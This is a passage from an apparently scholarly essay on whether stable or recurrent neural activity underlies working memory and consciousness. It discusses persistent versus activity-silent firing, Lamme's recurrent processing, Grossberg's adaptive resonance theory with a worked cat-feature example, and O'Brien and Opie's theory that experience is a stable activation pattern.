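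More recent results are mixed. In *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* (2026), a tone cued mice to respond to a later touch on the whiskers, and frontal activity settled into what looked like a fixed point within about 200 milliseconds. However, the plot uses two dimensions that together capture only a fifth to a quarter of the variation in activity. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* (2026) looked for attractors in a zebrafish smell area with the kind of wiring that should produce them. Responses to repeated presentations of an odour became more variable while the odour was present, whereas convergence to an attractor should have made them more similar.

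### Memory without continuous firing

Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed a rival mechanism in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008). When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in its outgoing terminals, and for a short time each further spike has a larger effect. Connections among recently active neurons are therefore stronger than usual, even if those neurons then fall silent, and a weak, unspecific input can bring back their pattern of activity. Mark Stokes called memories of this kind "activity-silent". According to *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026), the trace lasts about a second, and in one experiment a magnetic pulse to the head revived the brain activity associated with an item people were holding passively in memory.

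Mikael Lundqvist and Earl Miller combine these traces with short bursts of firing. *Gamma and beta bursts during working memory readout* describes fast bursts, at about 50 to 120 cycles per second, that accompany spikes carrying information about the remembered items. Slower bursts, at about 20 to 35 cycles per second, accompany the suppression of that information. Between bursts, the synapses hold the item. The network can hold several items by refreshing them in turn, but *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* explains that their number is limited because each trace fades if it isn't refreshed in time.

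If this is right, the firing rates alone don't satisfy x = f(x), and during a silent spell they may look the same as when there is no memory. The state would have to include the synaptic strengths, and even then it would cycle instead of settling.

The two camps exchanged essays in 2018. In the Picower Institute's account, *To understand working memory, scientists must resolve this debate*, Miller and Lundqvist argue that firing looks steady largely because it is averaged over many trials. Christos Constantinidis led the reply defending persistent activity. Since then, both sides have been able to examine single trials using probes that record hundreds of neurons at once.

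Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded an average of 329 units at a time in three monkeys and trained a program to identify the cue's location from the firing. Averaged over trials, the program did better than chance throughout the delay. On single trials, its performance alternated between "On" states of about 190 milliseconds and "Off" states of about 150. In Off states, firing fell to its level before the cue, and the cue's location explained 0.7 per cent of the variation in firing, compared with 8.2 per cent in On states. They then looked for pairs of neurons that fired in close succession, as they would if one were driving the other. Different cues produced different sets of pairs, even during Off states. This is consistent with memory being held in synapses, but the evidence is indirect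 because they inferred the connections from spikes.

Constantinidis's group reached a different conclusion in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (Mozumder, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They pooled the firing of all the neurons at a site. In one trial with the site's preferred location, the pooled firing stayed above baseline in 57 of 60 successive time bins. With a nonpreferred location, it was above baseline in only one, so an unlucky choice of cue could make persistent activity seem absent. The neurons did not fall silent together more often than chance would predict. But Mozumder and colleagues also found Off states, in which the neurons' preference for particular locations weakened by about 78 per cent. These states partly coincided in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and were more likely on error trials.

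The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that information about the cue comes and goes within a single trial, and Mozumder and colleagues accept that synaptic changes may help to bridge the lapses. They disagree about whether the firing really stops, and whether some of the information survives in neurons that the probe misses. Wang, who favours attractor models, says in *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity* that they are compatible with firing that varies over time and with intermittent bursts.

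Recent recordings from people have favoured persistent firing. In *Unattended working memory items are coded by persistent activity* (Paluch, Magnuski and colleagues, 2025), 12 people remembered images and shifted their attention from one to another. Neurons selective for the unattended image kept firing, even though unattended items had seemed to be the strongest case for the silent theory. The researchers could decode that image from these selected cells but not from all the recorded cells together. Science in Poland's *Sustained neural activity is needed to keep thoughts in working memory* notes that brain scans measure large groups of neurons, which may be why they had missed this activity. In *Hippocampal stimulation reveals causal role of persistent neural activity* (Daume and colleagues, 2025), 30 patients received two seconds of hippocampal stimulation while they held an image in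 mind. Persistent firing and accuracy both dropped, and the two effects were related from trial to trial. However, such strong stimulation could also have disrupted synaptic traces.

*Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* (2026) reports that rats were worse at learning to connect a signal with a shock that came after a gap when their prefrontal synapses lacked enough of a protein needed for short-term strengthening. This result is ambiguous, because stronger synapses could hold the memory without ongoing firing or could help neurons keep firing.

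*Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* (Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues, 2026) supports Ahissar's objection. In the mouse hippocampus, individual neurons keep themselves firing with the help of an ion channel called TRPC4. When the researchers reduced the channel, persistent firing decreased, and accuracy in a maze task with a 30-second delay fell from about 80 per cent to about 60. The firing encoded the mouse's present location, not the item to be remembered.

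### Recurrent processing theory

Victor Lamme gives feedback a more direct role in experience. In his account, signals from the eye first sweep forward through the visual areas in roughly a tenth of a second. By then, neurons have responded to edges, colours and faces, but the person is not yet conscious of them. Experience begins when the higher areas send signals back to the lower ones and they start to influence each other. If this exchange spreads to the frontal cortex, the person can also report what they see.

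The main evidence comes from masking, in which a second image, shown less than a tenth of a second after the first, makes the first one invisible. In *Masking Interrupts Figure-Ground Signals in V1* (2002), Lamme, Karl Zipser and Henk Spekreijse recorded from the primary visual cortex, V1, while monkeys looked for a figure that differed from its background only in texture. Neurons in V1 first respond to the lines in their small patch of the scene. A little later, they fire more strongly if the patch belongs to the figure, and this extra response depends on feedback. When the mask came soon enough to hide the figure, the first response was unchanged and the later one disappeared. Johannes Fahrenfort, Steven Scholte and Lamme found much the same in people, using electrodes on the scalp, in *Masking Disrupts Reentrant Processing in Human Visual Cortex* (2007). Higher visual areas still responded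 early to squares that the subjects could not detect.

These experiments are good evidence that masking interrupts feedback, but weaker evidence about consciousness, because the task itself needs the feedback. A square that differs from its surroundings only in texture is hard to find without comparing distant parts of the scene, so a brain that could not make this comparison would miss the square whether or not feedback also produces experience. The theory also does not need a fixed point, since a few rounds of exchange between areas would be enough.

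### What feedback adds to content

In the masking experiments, feedback gives V1 a better estimate of the scene. A V1 neuron's own patch of the scene is too small to show whether the lines belong to a square, so that information comes from areas that cover more of the scene. The neuron's activity then carries information about the square as well as the lines, but not about the activity itself. During a delay, feedback makes activity last longer. The activity represents the place of a flash, the direction of the next lick or the position of an eye, and it would represent the same thing if it lasted half as long.

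Some part of the brain may register how good a memory is. Panichello and colleagues found that the more confidently their program could read the cue from a monkey's neurons, the faster the monkey tended to respond. But a weak signal would also take longer to trigger an eye movement, even if nothing in the brain registered that it was weak. One could separate these explanations by letting monkeys skip a trial for a small, certain reward. If they skipped mainly when the memory had lapsed, something in the brain would be using information about the memory's condition. If an experimenter could also make them skip while the memory was intact, they would be mistaken about the memory rather than the cue.

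Kriegel's two-part account suggests looking at the feedback signals instead. When a higher visual area sends signals back to V1, one part of the overall pattern depends on another, but the same is true of the two-neuron loop. The case that the returning signal represents V1's activity would be stronger if the brain compared the two and responded differently when they didn't match.

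## Adaptive resonance theory

Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician and neuroscientist at Boston University, proposed in 1976 that the brain compares incoming signals with what it expects. In his adaptive resonance theory, or ART, a higher level of a network sends an expectation down to a lower level. If the signals fit it well enough, the two levels excite each other for a while, which Grossberg calls a resonance. If they don't fit, the network drops that expectation and tries another. Grossberg later argued that every conscious state is a resonance.

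### Learning quickly without forgetting

People can learn a new friend's face in an evening without forgetting what their parents look like. Many artificial networks are bad at this because the changes that store new memories also damage old ones. Making the connections harder to change protects old memories but slows learning. Grossberg named this the stability–plasticity dilemma. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, Grossberg (1984) also asks how a system can correct an error if none of its individual cells can detect it.

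Grossberg's examples come from animal conditioning. An animal that has learned to expect a shock after a flashing light will not learn to fear a tone that later accompanies the light, since the light already predicts the shock. But if the shock gets stronger when the tone is added, the animal learns to fear the tone, and if the shock gets weaker, it learns to find the tone a relief. When the shock changes unexpectedly, the animal can't know which of the many cues it was ignoring would have predicted the change. Grossberg concludes that the surprise must act on all the stored cues at once but affect attended and ignored cues differently.

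### One cycle of the network

Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, describe a network with two subsystems. The attentional subsystem has a level of feature detectors and a level of categories, with adjustable connections in both directions. The orienting subsystem responds to mismatches between the two levels. Suppose the network has five feature detectors, for whiskers, pointed ears, hooves, stripes and wings, and has already learned a category from plain-coloured cats. A striped cat now appears.

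1. The cat's whiskers, ears and stripes produce the input pattern (1,1,0,1,0).
2. The active detectors send signals up to the categories, which inhibit one another until one wins. Here the plain-cat category wins.
3. The winner sends down its expectation, (1,1,0,0,0). Features in both the input and the expectation stay active, and the detector for stripes falls silent.
4. The orienting subsystem compares the surviving features with the whole input. Two of the input's three features survive, so the match is 0.67.
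5. If the match reaches a threshold called vigilance, the network resonates and learns. If not, the orienting subsystem resets the category and the network searches for another.

Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, writes the test as an inequality. With ρ for vigilance, |I| for the number of features in the input and |X*| for the number that survive, a reset occurs when

ρ|I| − |X*| > 0

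At a vigilance of 0.6, the left side is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the network resonates. At 0.8 it is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, and the network resets.

During a resonance, the surviving features and the category excite each other. This keeps both active long enough for the connections, which change more slowly, to adjust. In the simplest version, the new expectation is the set of surviving features. In our example, the expectation was already (1,1,0,0,0), so learning doesn't change it. If it had also included hooves, the match would still have been 0.67, because only the input's features count in the test, and learning would have removed hooves from the expectation.

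A reset begins with a burst of arousal that reaches every category equally, since the orienting subsystem doesn't detect which cells caused the mismatch. Recently active cells have used up some of their transmitter, so they lose the renewed competition and another category wins. If no stored category fits, the search reaches unused cells, whose expectation initially includes every feature. All three of the cat's features then survive, the match is 1, and the network learns (1,1,0,1,0) as a new category.

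Vigilance therefore controls how broad the categories are. Feedback can adjust it. If the network classifies an F as a D, for example, vigilance rises just enough to force a new search. Carpenter and Grossberg also point out that the same mismatch matters less in a pattern with more features. If one feature in three fails to match, the match is 0.67, but if one in 31 fails, it is 0.97. At a vigilance of 0.8, the network would put the first pair of patterns in separate categories and the second pair in the same one.

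They later proved that learning of this kind eventually stabilizes, whatever the order of the inputs. In the simple version, this is because learning only removes features, so a five-feature expectation can change at most five times. Memories can still lose detail before then. For example, suppose vigilance is still 0.8, but a new network receives the striped cat first and a plain one second. Both of the plain cat's features match, so the network resonates and its expectation shrinks from (1,1,0,1,0) to (1,1,0,0,0). When the striped cat returns, it no longer fits the category it created, and the network has to learn it again, after which both memories last.

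### Whether a resonance is a fixed point

While the input stays the same, a simple resonance satisfies x = f(x), because the surviving features select the category and the category's expectation preserves those features. But the loop that is reset at a vigilance of 0.8 would also sustain itself if the orienting subsystem did not reset it. Whether a loop is reset depends on the vigilance test, which is not part of the equation.

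More realistic resonances often aren't fixed points. Grossberg predicted in 1976 that many would be "order-preserving limit cycles", in which the features' activities rise and fall together without changing their order of strength. By contrast, a theorem he proved with Michael Cohen in 1983 guarantees that a large class of networks with symmetric connections, including a version of Hopfield's, will reach equilibrium instead of oscillating indefinitely (Grossberg, 2021, *Toward Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*).

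Resonances also end by themselves. In Grossberg's equation for habituation, the available transmitter y recovers at one rate and runs down at another when a signal S passes:

dy/dt = H(K − y) − LSy

With K = 1, H = 0.1, L = 0.3 and a steady signal of 1, the transmitter falls from 1 towards 0.25. If the loop needs a transmitter level of at least 0.4 to sustain itself, it collapses after about four units of time. The resonance is then metastable, meaning that it lasts for a while and ends without outside disturbance.

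### The claim about consciousness

Grossberg claims that all conscious states are resonant states, but that not all resonant states are conscious. A resonance without experience therefore does not contradict his claim, whether it occurs in the seven-neuron network or in the ART system that Boeing used to retrieve designs from a collection of millions of aircraft parts.

Grossberg's accounts of the claim's history differ a little. Grossberg (1999), in *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness*, calls it "a central hypothesis of ART since its inception" and says only that the converse is "not yet asserted". By 2013 he was giving examples of unconscious resonances. Grossberg (2020), in *A Unified Neural Theory of Conscious Seeing, Hearing, Feeling, and Knowing*, says that ART "was not derived to explain consciousness" and that the link became clear as its explanations matured.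 *A Plastic Temporal Brain Code for Conscious State Generation*, a 2009 review, likewise describes a theory of learning that Grossberg later extended to conscious perception. The order matters because evidence that ART explains learning isn't automatically evidence that it explains experience.

In 2013 Grossberg named five resonances that support conscious experience. By 2017 there were six, with hearing a sound now separate from recognizing its source. INNS's *Explaining Conscious Experience with Brain Resonance*, the announcement of a lecture he gave that year, lists them:

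| Resonance | Experience it supports |
|---|---|
| Surface-shroud | Seeing visual qualities |
| Feature-category | Recognizing visual objects and scenes |
| Stream-shroud | Hearing sounds |
| Spectral-pitch-and-timbre | Recognizing the sources of sounds |
| Item-list | Recognizing speech and language |
| Cognitive-emotional | Having feelings and recognizing them |

A "shroud" is a pattern of spatial attention that fits the shape of an object's surface. In vision, it forms in the parietal cortex and resonates with a representation of the surface in visual area V4. The cat example is a simplified version of a feature-category resonance, which in the brain links V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. Grossberg collected this work in a 2021 book, *Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain*. *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (Grossberg, 2025) uses the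 same six resonances to model how a child learns what sentences mean while a teacher describes a scene.

### Resonances that stay unconscious

Grossberg names two main exceptions. A resonance between the parietal and prefrontal cortex helps to release thoughts and actions at the right moment, and one between the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus stabilizes the learning of places. He holds that neither can become conscious, because neither includes feature detectors that respond to the outer senses or to inner ones such as those behind emotion. Closer to Truth's *Grossberg's Adaptive Resonance Theory* generalizes this into a law that only resonances with feature-based representations can become conscious.

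This is a reasonable guess, but the warning from Doerig and colleagues about added conditions applies to it, because the feature detectors now separate the conscious resonances from the rest. It also leaves open whether a resonance with feature detectors is always conscious. This matters for *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, a 2019 plan for a robot with resonances of the kinds that support consciousness in humans. The theory as stated doesn't settle whether the robot would experience anything.

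Grossberg also explains why people have no conscious access to how their motor skills work. To reach for a cup, the brain subtracts the arm's present position from the target position and moves the arm until the difference is zero. The circuit is then at rest, but with a difference of zero, its two levels cannot excite each other. A circuit can therefore settle without resonating, and Grossberg counts such a circuit as unconscious. People can still feel where their arm is with their eyes shut, so he would have to attribute that feeling to some other representation of the arm.

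### The evidence

Much of the support for the theory comes from models that reproduce data collected earlier. In 1980 Bruno Repp published experiments in which people heard the syllable "ib", a short silence, and then "ba" or "ga". When the silence was brief enough, they heard only one consonant, as in "iba" or "iga". The silence could be 100 to 150 milliseconds longer for "iba" than for "iga" before people heard two consonants.

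In 1997 Grossberg, Ian Boardman and Michael Cohen fitted these results with an ART model. When the second consonant is another "b", it joins the resonance the first one started, and the listener hears a single sound across the silence. A "g" doesn't match, so it resets the network. If the silence lasts long enough, habituation ends the first resonance and the second "b" starts a new one. The modellers already knew the results they were fitting. The model explains when the percept changes, but it doesn't show that resonance makes the percept conscious.

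Other predictions came before the data, at least on Grossberg's own account:

- In 1976 he predicted that feedback from V1 to the thalamus would obey ART's matching rule. Adam Sillito's group reported in 1994 that this feedback affects only those thalamic cells that the retina is also exciting.
- His 1976 prediction of synchronized oscillations preceded the well-known recordings of them by Reinhard Eckhorn's group in 1988 and by Charles Gray and Wolf Singer in 1989.
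- In 2008 he and Massimiliano Versace predicted that good matches produce fast gamma oscillations and mismatches produce slower beta ones. He cites later support from several areas, including V1 and the hippocampus.
- In 2006 he and Don Seidman predicted that some autistic people have unusually high vigilance and so learn overly specific categories. He cites two experiments on this without giving their results.

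The first two are successes for a theory of attention and learning, but they are much weaker evidence about consciousness, especially since the early recordings of oscillations came from anaesthetised cats. That doesn't contradict Grossberg, who allows unconscious resonances, but it means finding a resonance is not evidence of experience. The gamma and beta results also have a rival explanation, because Lundqvist and Miller link similar rhythms to reading out and suppressing working memory.

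Grossberg's 1984 article predicted patterns in brain waves recorded from the scalp. A mismatch should produce a wave called the N200, and the reset that follows should produce another, the P300. When a viewer's interpretation of an ambiguous picture switches, a P300 should occur without an N200 before it. Grossberg conceded that the theory could be right about the brain but wrong about what these waves measure, so a failed prediction would not count heavily against the theory.

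Testing the claim about consciousness itself would require looking for a clear experience without resonance. The earlier suggestion that people grasp the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone would be such a case if it held up. Delays of 100 milliseconds or more before people become aware of a sound fit ART, but they fit Lamme's theory just as well, since any kind of feedback takes time. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a 2021 review by other researchers, repeats that ART requires resonance for consciousness but doesn't treat every resonance as conscious. That makes the claim harder to test, because unconscious resonances can't count against it.

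The 2020 article was a reply to Doerig and colleagues, whose objections about small networks and feedforward substitutes also apply to ART. Grossberg answered that sorting models into small and large is unhelpful, because consciousness depends on several processing stages in a particular order. This seems right as a description of ART, though it again shifts the explanation away from resonance. He also argued that no feedforward network can reproduce ART's feedback circuits, but this doesn't answer the objection that a feedforward network could produce the same behaviour.

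### What the expectation is about

ART comes closer to Kriegel's two-part account than the earlier examples where the only evidence was x = f(x). In the pair of neurons that excited each other, a mismatch didn't show which neuron was wrong. In ART, when the match is too poor, the network keeps the input and drops the category, so a mismatch counts as an error in the expectation. Cutting the downward connections would end the resonance but leave both levels in place.

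It is not yet clear whether the expectation represents the input activity, which is part of the same overall state, or the cat. Grossberg's 1999 article describes top-down signals as representing "what the bottom-up signal patterns should be", but it also describes resonance as a consensus between "what is expected and what is there in the outside world". Deciding between these readings would require cases in which the expectation fits only the input activity or only the cat.

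In phonemic restoration, which Richard Warren's group discovered, people hear a speech sound that noise has replaced. If a burst of noise comes just before "eel is on the orange", they hear "peel". If the last word is "wagon", they hear "wheel". Arthur Samuel found that this works when the noise contains the frequencies of the missing sound. With silence instead of noise, people hear no extra consonant. In ART, the listener's expectation selects those frequencies from the noise and suppresses the rest. The expectation fits the activity in the auditory system because the frequencies are there, but the listener is still wrong about the speaker, who never said the consonant.

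In the opposite case, suppose a faulty stripe detector fires when a plain cat appears, and vigilance is 0.8. The expectation (1,1,0,0,0) is right about the cat but doesn't match the network's activity, so the network resets and creates a category for a striped cat that isn't there. The reset is a malfunction because the expectation's job is to help the network sort animals, though it would be correct if that job were to describe the network's activity.

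A defender could reply that the matching circuit is the first consumer of the expectation, and that it checks the expectation only against the input activity. This is true, but a thermostat also compares its dial setting with its sensor reading, and the setting is about the room. I think the expectation is likewise about the cat, and the input activity is the evidence the network checks it against.

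The orienting subsystem is a better place to look for information about the network's own state. Grossberg writes that the attentional subsystem has information about how it is categorizing the input but not about whether the category is correct, while the reverse is true of the orienting subsystem. The orienting subsystem's reset signal is therefore about the fit between two parts of the network, and the search that follows depends on this signal. But the signal comes from outside the resonance, like that of the decision neurons in the model of familiarity, which suits a higher-order theory better than a same-order one. It also occurs when the match fails and is absent during resonance, which is when Grossberg thinks experience can occur.

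*Why the Brain Knows More than We Do* (2011) finds "meta-representations of knowledge" in ART at the point where unconscious representations become available to experience. The cat network offers little support for that reading, because its category summarizes features of cats and contains nothing about the network's own knowledge. Grossberg was more cautious in 1999, writing that learned expectations "set the stage for achieving internal self-awareness".

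Grossberg's explanation of why consciousness evolved offers a more promising candidate. The blind spot and blood vessels leave gaps in the retinal image, which later stages of vision fill in. Reaching for something based on an incomplete image could be disastrous. He proposes that resonance, and consciousness with it, begins at the stage where the representation is complete enough to guide action. In Closer to Truth's summary, conscious states "mark" such representations.

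When someone reaches for a cup, completeness is a property of the brain's representation of the cup, not of the cup itself. If the brain used resonance as a sign of completeness, a resonance that began too early would wrongly indicate that the representation was complete, and the hand might miss. The resonance would then be a self-representing state in a fairly demanding sense, because the brain would use it to guide the reach and it could be wrong. However, the wiring between V4 and the parietal cortex could produce the resonance at that stage whether or not the gaps had been filled. In that case, the hand would follow whichever signals reached it, and nothing in the brain would track whether the representation was complete.

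## The theory that experience consists of stable activity patterns

Grossberg ties consciousness to resonance but allows for resonances that nobody experiences. In *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) propose instead that an experience is a stable pattern of activity in one of the brain's networks, and that every such pattern is an experience. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with about thirty commentaries, most of them critical.

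### Vehicles and processes

The vehicle of a representation is the physical thing that has the content, as ink on paper is the vehicle of a written sentence. On a process theory of consciousness, a representation becomes conscious because of what the brain does with it. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, for example, many specialized processors compete to broadcast their contents to the rest of the brain. A representation that loses stays unconscious, even if it is otherwise just like one that wins. On a vehicle theory, consciousness depends only on what kind of representation a state is, not on what the rest of the brain does with it.

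A vehicle theory has to explain how people can know so much that they aren't experiencing. A conventional computer can use a fact only after encoding it as a string of symbols. O'Brien and Opie argue that if the mind worked this way, it would need a vast number of explicit symbols that nobody experiences, and a vehicle theory would fail. But a neural network can use knowledge without encoding it in symbols. In the Hopfield network that stored three patterns, the weights hold all three at once and all three affect every update, yet the units settle into only one pattern at a time. On this account, the knowledge in the weights and the settling process are unconscious, and the resulting pattern is conscious.

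### Why the pattern has to be stable

On this theory, a pattern is stable when the neurons in a network fire simultaneously at a constant rate. Its proponents argue that until a network settles into such a pattern, its activity changes too fast to form a single object with a fixed interpretation, so it can't represent anything explicitly. Stability also matters because other networks need steady input before they can settle. Neurons keep firing at random rates during dreamless sleep, so if any activity were enough for experience, we would have experiences throughout dreamless sleep. The stream of consciousness can still seem continuous because networks can settle many times a second.

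The argument about interpretation is weaker than it looks, because the single unit that climbed from 0.1 to 0.9575 had a definite value at every step. At 0.375, it lacked only duration. In their commentary, Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez add that one network can start processing before the network that feeds it has settled. They cite the attractor networks that Donald Mathis and Michael Mozer simulated in 1995, in which unsettled patterns already affect later processing.

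A second unit shows how this can happen. Let it follow the rule

y(t+1) = tanh(2y(t) + x(t))

where x is the activity of the first unit, and start it at 0. The first unit goes through 0.1, 0.197 and 0.375, and then someone switches it off. Meanwhile the second unit has gone to 0.10, 0.38 and 0.81. With no further input it continues to 0.92 and 0.95, and settles at 0.9575. O'Brien and Opie write that "stability begets stability", but here an unsettled pattern was enough.

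The theory also implies that a person's experience at any moment is a collection of many separate experiences, because hundreds or even thousands of networks may be stable at once. Some evidence from brain damage fits this. One woman lost the ability to see motion, so that tea seemed to freeze as she poured it, while the rest of her vision appeared normal.

The other consequence is that a network simulated on an ordinary computer has no experiences, even if its activity settles into a stable pattern. The computer stores numbers that describe each unit's activity, and O'Brien and Opie compare this to a simulated hurricane, which is not a hurricane. This argument doesn't settle whether a network built from silicon chips, with one chip for each neuron, would be conscious. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complains that they never quite say.

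### Related proposals

David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 1986 that consciousness is a sequence of stable states, each of which is an interpretation. However, they took the contents of consciousness to be the average activity of certain units over a few hundred milliseconds. If a network settled slowly, the person would therefore experience an average of several changing patterns. In 1988 Smolensky held that a pattern must be large and fairly long-lasting to be conscious, but did not think this was enough. The philosopher Dan Lloyd identified conscious states with patterns of activation in general, whether or not they were stable. O'Brien and Opie hold that stability is necessary and sufficient for a pattern to be conscious.

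Jameson (2014), in *Acausality and the Machian Mind*, proposes that each conscious moment corresponds to a stable fixed point, x* = R(x*), in something like a Hopfield network, although he leaves open where consciousness itself comes from. His example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a box facing either of two ways. A Hopfield network can have one fixed point for each interpretation. He also finds it natural that conscious moments resemble recalled memories, since the memories we know of began as conscious moments.

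Jameson comes closer than O'Brien and Opie to giving a network knowledge of its own condition. He thinks small disturbances around a fixed point let the system sense the point by contrast with nearby alternatives, and he writes, "Knowing is the surety of the stable fixed point." A disturbance to the single unit does fade, but nothing in that network registers the fading. Jameson also says the feeling of knowing is often wrong. The mistake is then usually about the thing known, such as which way a box faces, and the network may be just as stable as it seems.

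### Whether stability depends on the observer

Daniel Dennett and Chris Westbury object that a network is stable only relative to whatever samples it. Suppose a neuron's activity alternates between 0.9 and 0.3. A second network that reads it at every other step receives a constant 0.9, and one that averages over two steps gets a constant 0.6. A network that sorts its input into "high" and "low" will likewise register no change when activity varies between 0.7 and 0.9. Each of these networks could respond exactly as it would to a neuron that fired at a constant rate.

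In *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, Schröder (1999) finds a similar gap in the definition. Without a time scale, any pattern counts as stable over a short enough interval. In an artificial network, one can hold the input constant and wait for the output to stop changing. But the brain's input never stops changing, so a new output might be a stable response or just a stage on the way to one.

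One could define stability by a standard, such as a firing rate that stays within 5 per cent of its average for 50 milliseconds. Whether a network meets this standard is a fact about the network, so Dennett and Westbury go too far if they mean that no kind of stability is intrinsic. It is harder to say why experience should begin at 50 milliseconds and not at 40. O'Brien and Opie can't explain this by saying that the next network needs 50 milliseconds to read the pattern, even though they emphasize that other networks can read stable patterns. They hold that a stable pattern is an experience even if it has no effect on any other network, and without this claim theirs would be a process theory.

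### Whether stability is enough

The psychologists Gezinus Wolters and Hans Phaf think that stable states may be necessary for consciousness but are not sufficient. In their view, settling into a stable state provides only the ingredients for experience, which also requires several working memories. They think these memories evolved when animals became able to run through the cycle of seeing an object, responding and seeing the result when the object was absent. These loops let the brain hold on to representations and rearrange them.

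O'Brien and Opie considered combining vehicles with processes but set the idea aside until researchers had explored the simpler options. Wolters and Phaf reply that their theory already combines the two, because settling is a process that selects one representation from many.

Some stable patterns also seem not to be experienced. Cleeremans and Jiménez mention the light receptors of the retina, whose activity can be stable although nobody is directly aware of it. Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes add sustained activity in the spinal cord, and the small networks discussed earlier raise the same problem. O'Brien and Opie accept that people experience much that they don't attend to, such as the pressure of a chair. This is plausible for the chair because people notice the pressure as soon as someone mentions it, but shifting attention doesn't reveal the pattern on the receptors.

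Other commentators doubt that stability is necessary. Lloyd asks why a brain state that changed slowly but steadily would not be conscious. Annie Vinter and Pierre Perruchet object that, on this theory, a network would have no experiences while it was learning, since its weights would still be changing. This objection seems to confuse changes in weights with changes in activity. A network can settle on a response to each input while its weights go on changing between inputs.

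### Unconscious representations

The theory is false if even one explicit representation is unconscious. The psychologist Velmans thinks many are, and describes an experiment by John Groeger. People had to complete the sentence "She looked ___ in her new coat" with either "smug" or "cosy", while the word "snug" was played into their unattended ear. When "snug" was just loud enough to detect, they tended to choose "smug", which sounds similar. When it was too quiet to detect, they tended to choose "cosy", which is closer in meaning.

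O'Brien and Opie generally answer such experiments by arguing that people may be briefly aware of things they later fail to report. Some earlier results of this kind disappeared when experimenters controlled attention better. D.B., a well-known blindsight patient, insisted that he was guessing whether he had been shown an X or an O, but he sometimes felt that the shape was "jagged" or "smooth". Groeger's result is harder to explain this way. If people were faintly aware of the quiet word, it should have had a weaker version of the louder word's effect, but it pushed them towards the other answer.

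A better defence comes from two critics of the theory, Marco Zorzi and Carlo Umiltà. Their criticism relies on patients with neglect, who ignore everything on their left after damage to the right side of the brain. A picture on the neglected side still speeds up their response to a related picture on the right. Zorzi and Umiltà suggest that the neglected picture may produce a representation that fails to become stable. If so, the patients are not a counterexample to the claim that all stable patterns are conscious. But the unsettled pattern must then affect other networks, as it did in the two-unit example, and O'Brien and Opie lose one of their main reasons for treating stable patterns as special.

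Schröder raises two further problems. First, successful theories of perception often include representations that nobody experiences. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, the brain represents changes in light intensity before it represents surfaces and objects. Second, it isn't clear that explicitness is a property of the vehicle alone. A coded message is explicit in the sense that it is a definite string of letters, but not in the sense that a reader can easily understand it. If explicit information has to be easy to use, then whether a pattern is explicit depends on the rest of the brain, and the vehicle theory becomes a process theory.

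### Correlation and identity

Bram van Heuveln and Eric Dietrich point out that even if experiments showed that stable patterns and experiences always occur together, this would not make them the same thing. A car turns left whenever the driver turns the wheel left, but these are two events. Van Heuveln and Dietrich also argue that patterns and experiences must differ because scientists can observe a stable pattern in someone else's brain but not that person's experience. This argument is weaker, because people can know a single thing in two ways without realizing it, as people once knew water without knowing it was H₂O.

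O'Brien and Opie reply that their theory is no worse off here than any other, and that it can explain some of the structure of experience. One can treat each pattern in a colour network as a point in a space, with similar colours close together and red far from green. Differences between colours and sounds would come from differences between whole networks, such as their number of neurons and how these connect. They hope that enough detail of this kind will eventually make it inconceivable for a creature to have the patterns without the experiences.

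Velmans is unconvinced. If engineers built a network whose patterns formed a space unlike that of any human sense, we could know the exact shape of that space and still have no idea what the network experienced, if it experienced anything.

### What the stable patterns are about

On O'Brien and Opie's theory, when a colour network settles into a pattern that represents blue, the person has an experience of blue. Kriegel would also require the experience to represent itself, but O'Brien and Opie do without this requirement and the Transitivity Principle, the idea that a conscious state is one whose subject is aware of being in it. Lloyd would drop even the requirement that the pattern represent blue. He argues that a brain assembled a moment ago could have experiences just like ours, although it had no past contact with anything for them to be about.

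Perner and Dienes think leaving out self-awareness is a mistake. They argue that nobody could sincerely claim to be conscious that a banana is yellow while having no idea whether they saw it, heard about it or just knew it. McDermott objects that the theory doesn't explain why people can introspect at all. A person could have many stable patterns without having access to most of them.

O'Brien and Opie suggest that the sense of being a single subject comes from the story people keep telling themselves about their lives, or from the fact that sight, hearing and touch all place their objects around the same point in space. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that infants and dogs have no such story, and that someone could put one together only from experiences that were already theirs. A shared location doesn't work either, since a pregnant woman and her fetus might both be conscious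 in almost the same place. Both suggestions derive the self from what certain patterns represent, and those patterns are no more stable than the ones that represent a banana.

The philosopher Natika Newton makes the best case that stability contributes something to self-awareness. She thinks a stable pattern stretches out the present moment, so people can experience a sight and their response to it together. This would explain why we seem to experience our own experiencing. But in her account the brain also receives signals about the body's responses and holds them in working memory. If it held only the sight of a banana, the person would just see the banana for longer.

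## Settled states against passing states in the brain

People who keep looking at a Necker cube see it flip from one orientation to the other every few seconds. Jameson's fixed points could account for the two ways of seeing the cube, but a network at a fixed point stays there until something pushes it out. Binocular rivalry raises the same problem. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, most people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although neither picture changes. Cosmelli and Thompson (2007) use this alternation in *Mountains and valleys* to compare the flow of experience with the flow of activity in the brain.

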